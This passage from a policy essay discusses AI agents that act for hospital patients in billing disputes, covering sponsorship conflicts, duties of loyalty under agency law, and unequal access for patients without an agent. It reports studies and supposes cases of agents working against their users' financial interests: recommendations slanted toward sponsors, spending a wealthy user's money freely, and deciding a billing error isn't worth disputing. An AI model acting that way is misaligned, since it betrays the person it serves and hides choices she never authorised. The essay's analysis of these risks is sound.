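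Recovery works better for money than for secrets, because the hospital can refund a payment but can't unlearn that the patient would have paid $400. The framework also fits bill disputes awkwardly. The hospital would both write the common rules and be a party to the dispute, so someone outside the billing department should hear appeals. Reid and colleagues also want organisations to test their agents together before using them. A patient can't arrange that for a three-day stay, but her agent's provider could run the tests with the makers of hospital billing systems.

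### Whose interest does the agent serve?

Even a secure, careful agent that bargains well can favour whoever pays its provider. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The paper warns that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well.

In a hospital, the sponsor might be a pharmacy, a law firm or a company that lends money for medical bills. The recording app Kin already connects patients to drug coupons from GoodRx. A coupon may well save the patient money, so a commercial link isn't always bad for her. It would be worse if the agent's provider earned a fee for each loan and the agent suggested borrowing before checking whether the bill was correct.

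Users can counteract some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that one short instruction from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models it tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Those products matter most in medicine. A feverish patient is also unlikely to know to give the instruction.

Removing the sponsors wouldn't solve everything. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that agents with access to a user's inbox or profile could work against her financial interests even when told to serve them. In its example, an agent that knew nothing about the user chose a $91 economy ticket. An agent that learns she is well off might spend her money more freely, although she never asked it to. A billing agent on her phone might likewise decide that a $300 error isn't worth disputing.

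Under American agency law, a human agent must act loyally for the person she represents, stay within her authority, keep confidences, be candid, and be diligent. Liu turned these duties into tests for AI agents. Senator Warner's bill would impose some similar duties on registered providers. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot advertising to minors but not to adults, so it wouldn't protect most hospital patients.

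The duty of loyalty should at least bar the agent from taking payment from anyone it is negotiating with. It may be acceptable for the agent to earn a commission on other products if it tells the patient and she is well enough to consider it. Patients on a ward are often too ill to do that, which is a good reason to keep sponsored suggestions out of conversations about treatment and bills.

### Patients without a capable agent

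Banning all advertising could make access less equal. *Monetizing Intelligence* uses an economic model to show that advertising can make it profitable to provide a useful service to people who would get none if providers earned money only from subscriptions. A patient who can't afford a subscription might reasonably prefer an agent with advertisements to no agent.

Older patients are especially likely to go without an agent. In the Pew survey, Americans aged 65 and over were half as likely as adults generally to use chatbots for health. If hospitals reduce bills only for people who argue, patients without agents will pay more for the same care. They may also wait longer for a nurse who is busy answering other patients' agents.

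A hospital can reduce both problems without giving everyone an agent. It can answer messages in order of medical urgency, so that an agent gains nothing by sending the same question three times. When one patient's assistant discovers a charge for a cancelled scan, the hospital can check other patients' bills for the same mistake and correct those too. Because it has everyone's bills, it can also compare what patients with and without agents pay for the same treatment. Patients probably won't be able to tell if they are getting worse deals, just as the employees in Anthropic's experiment couldn't tell that their agents were.
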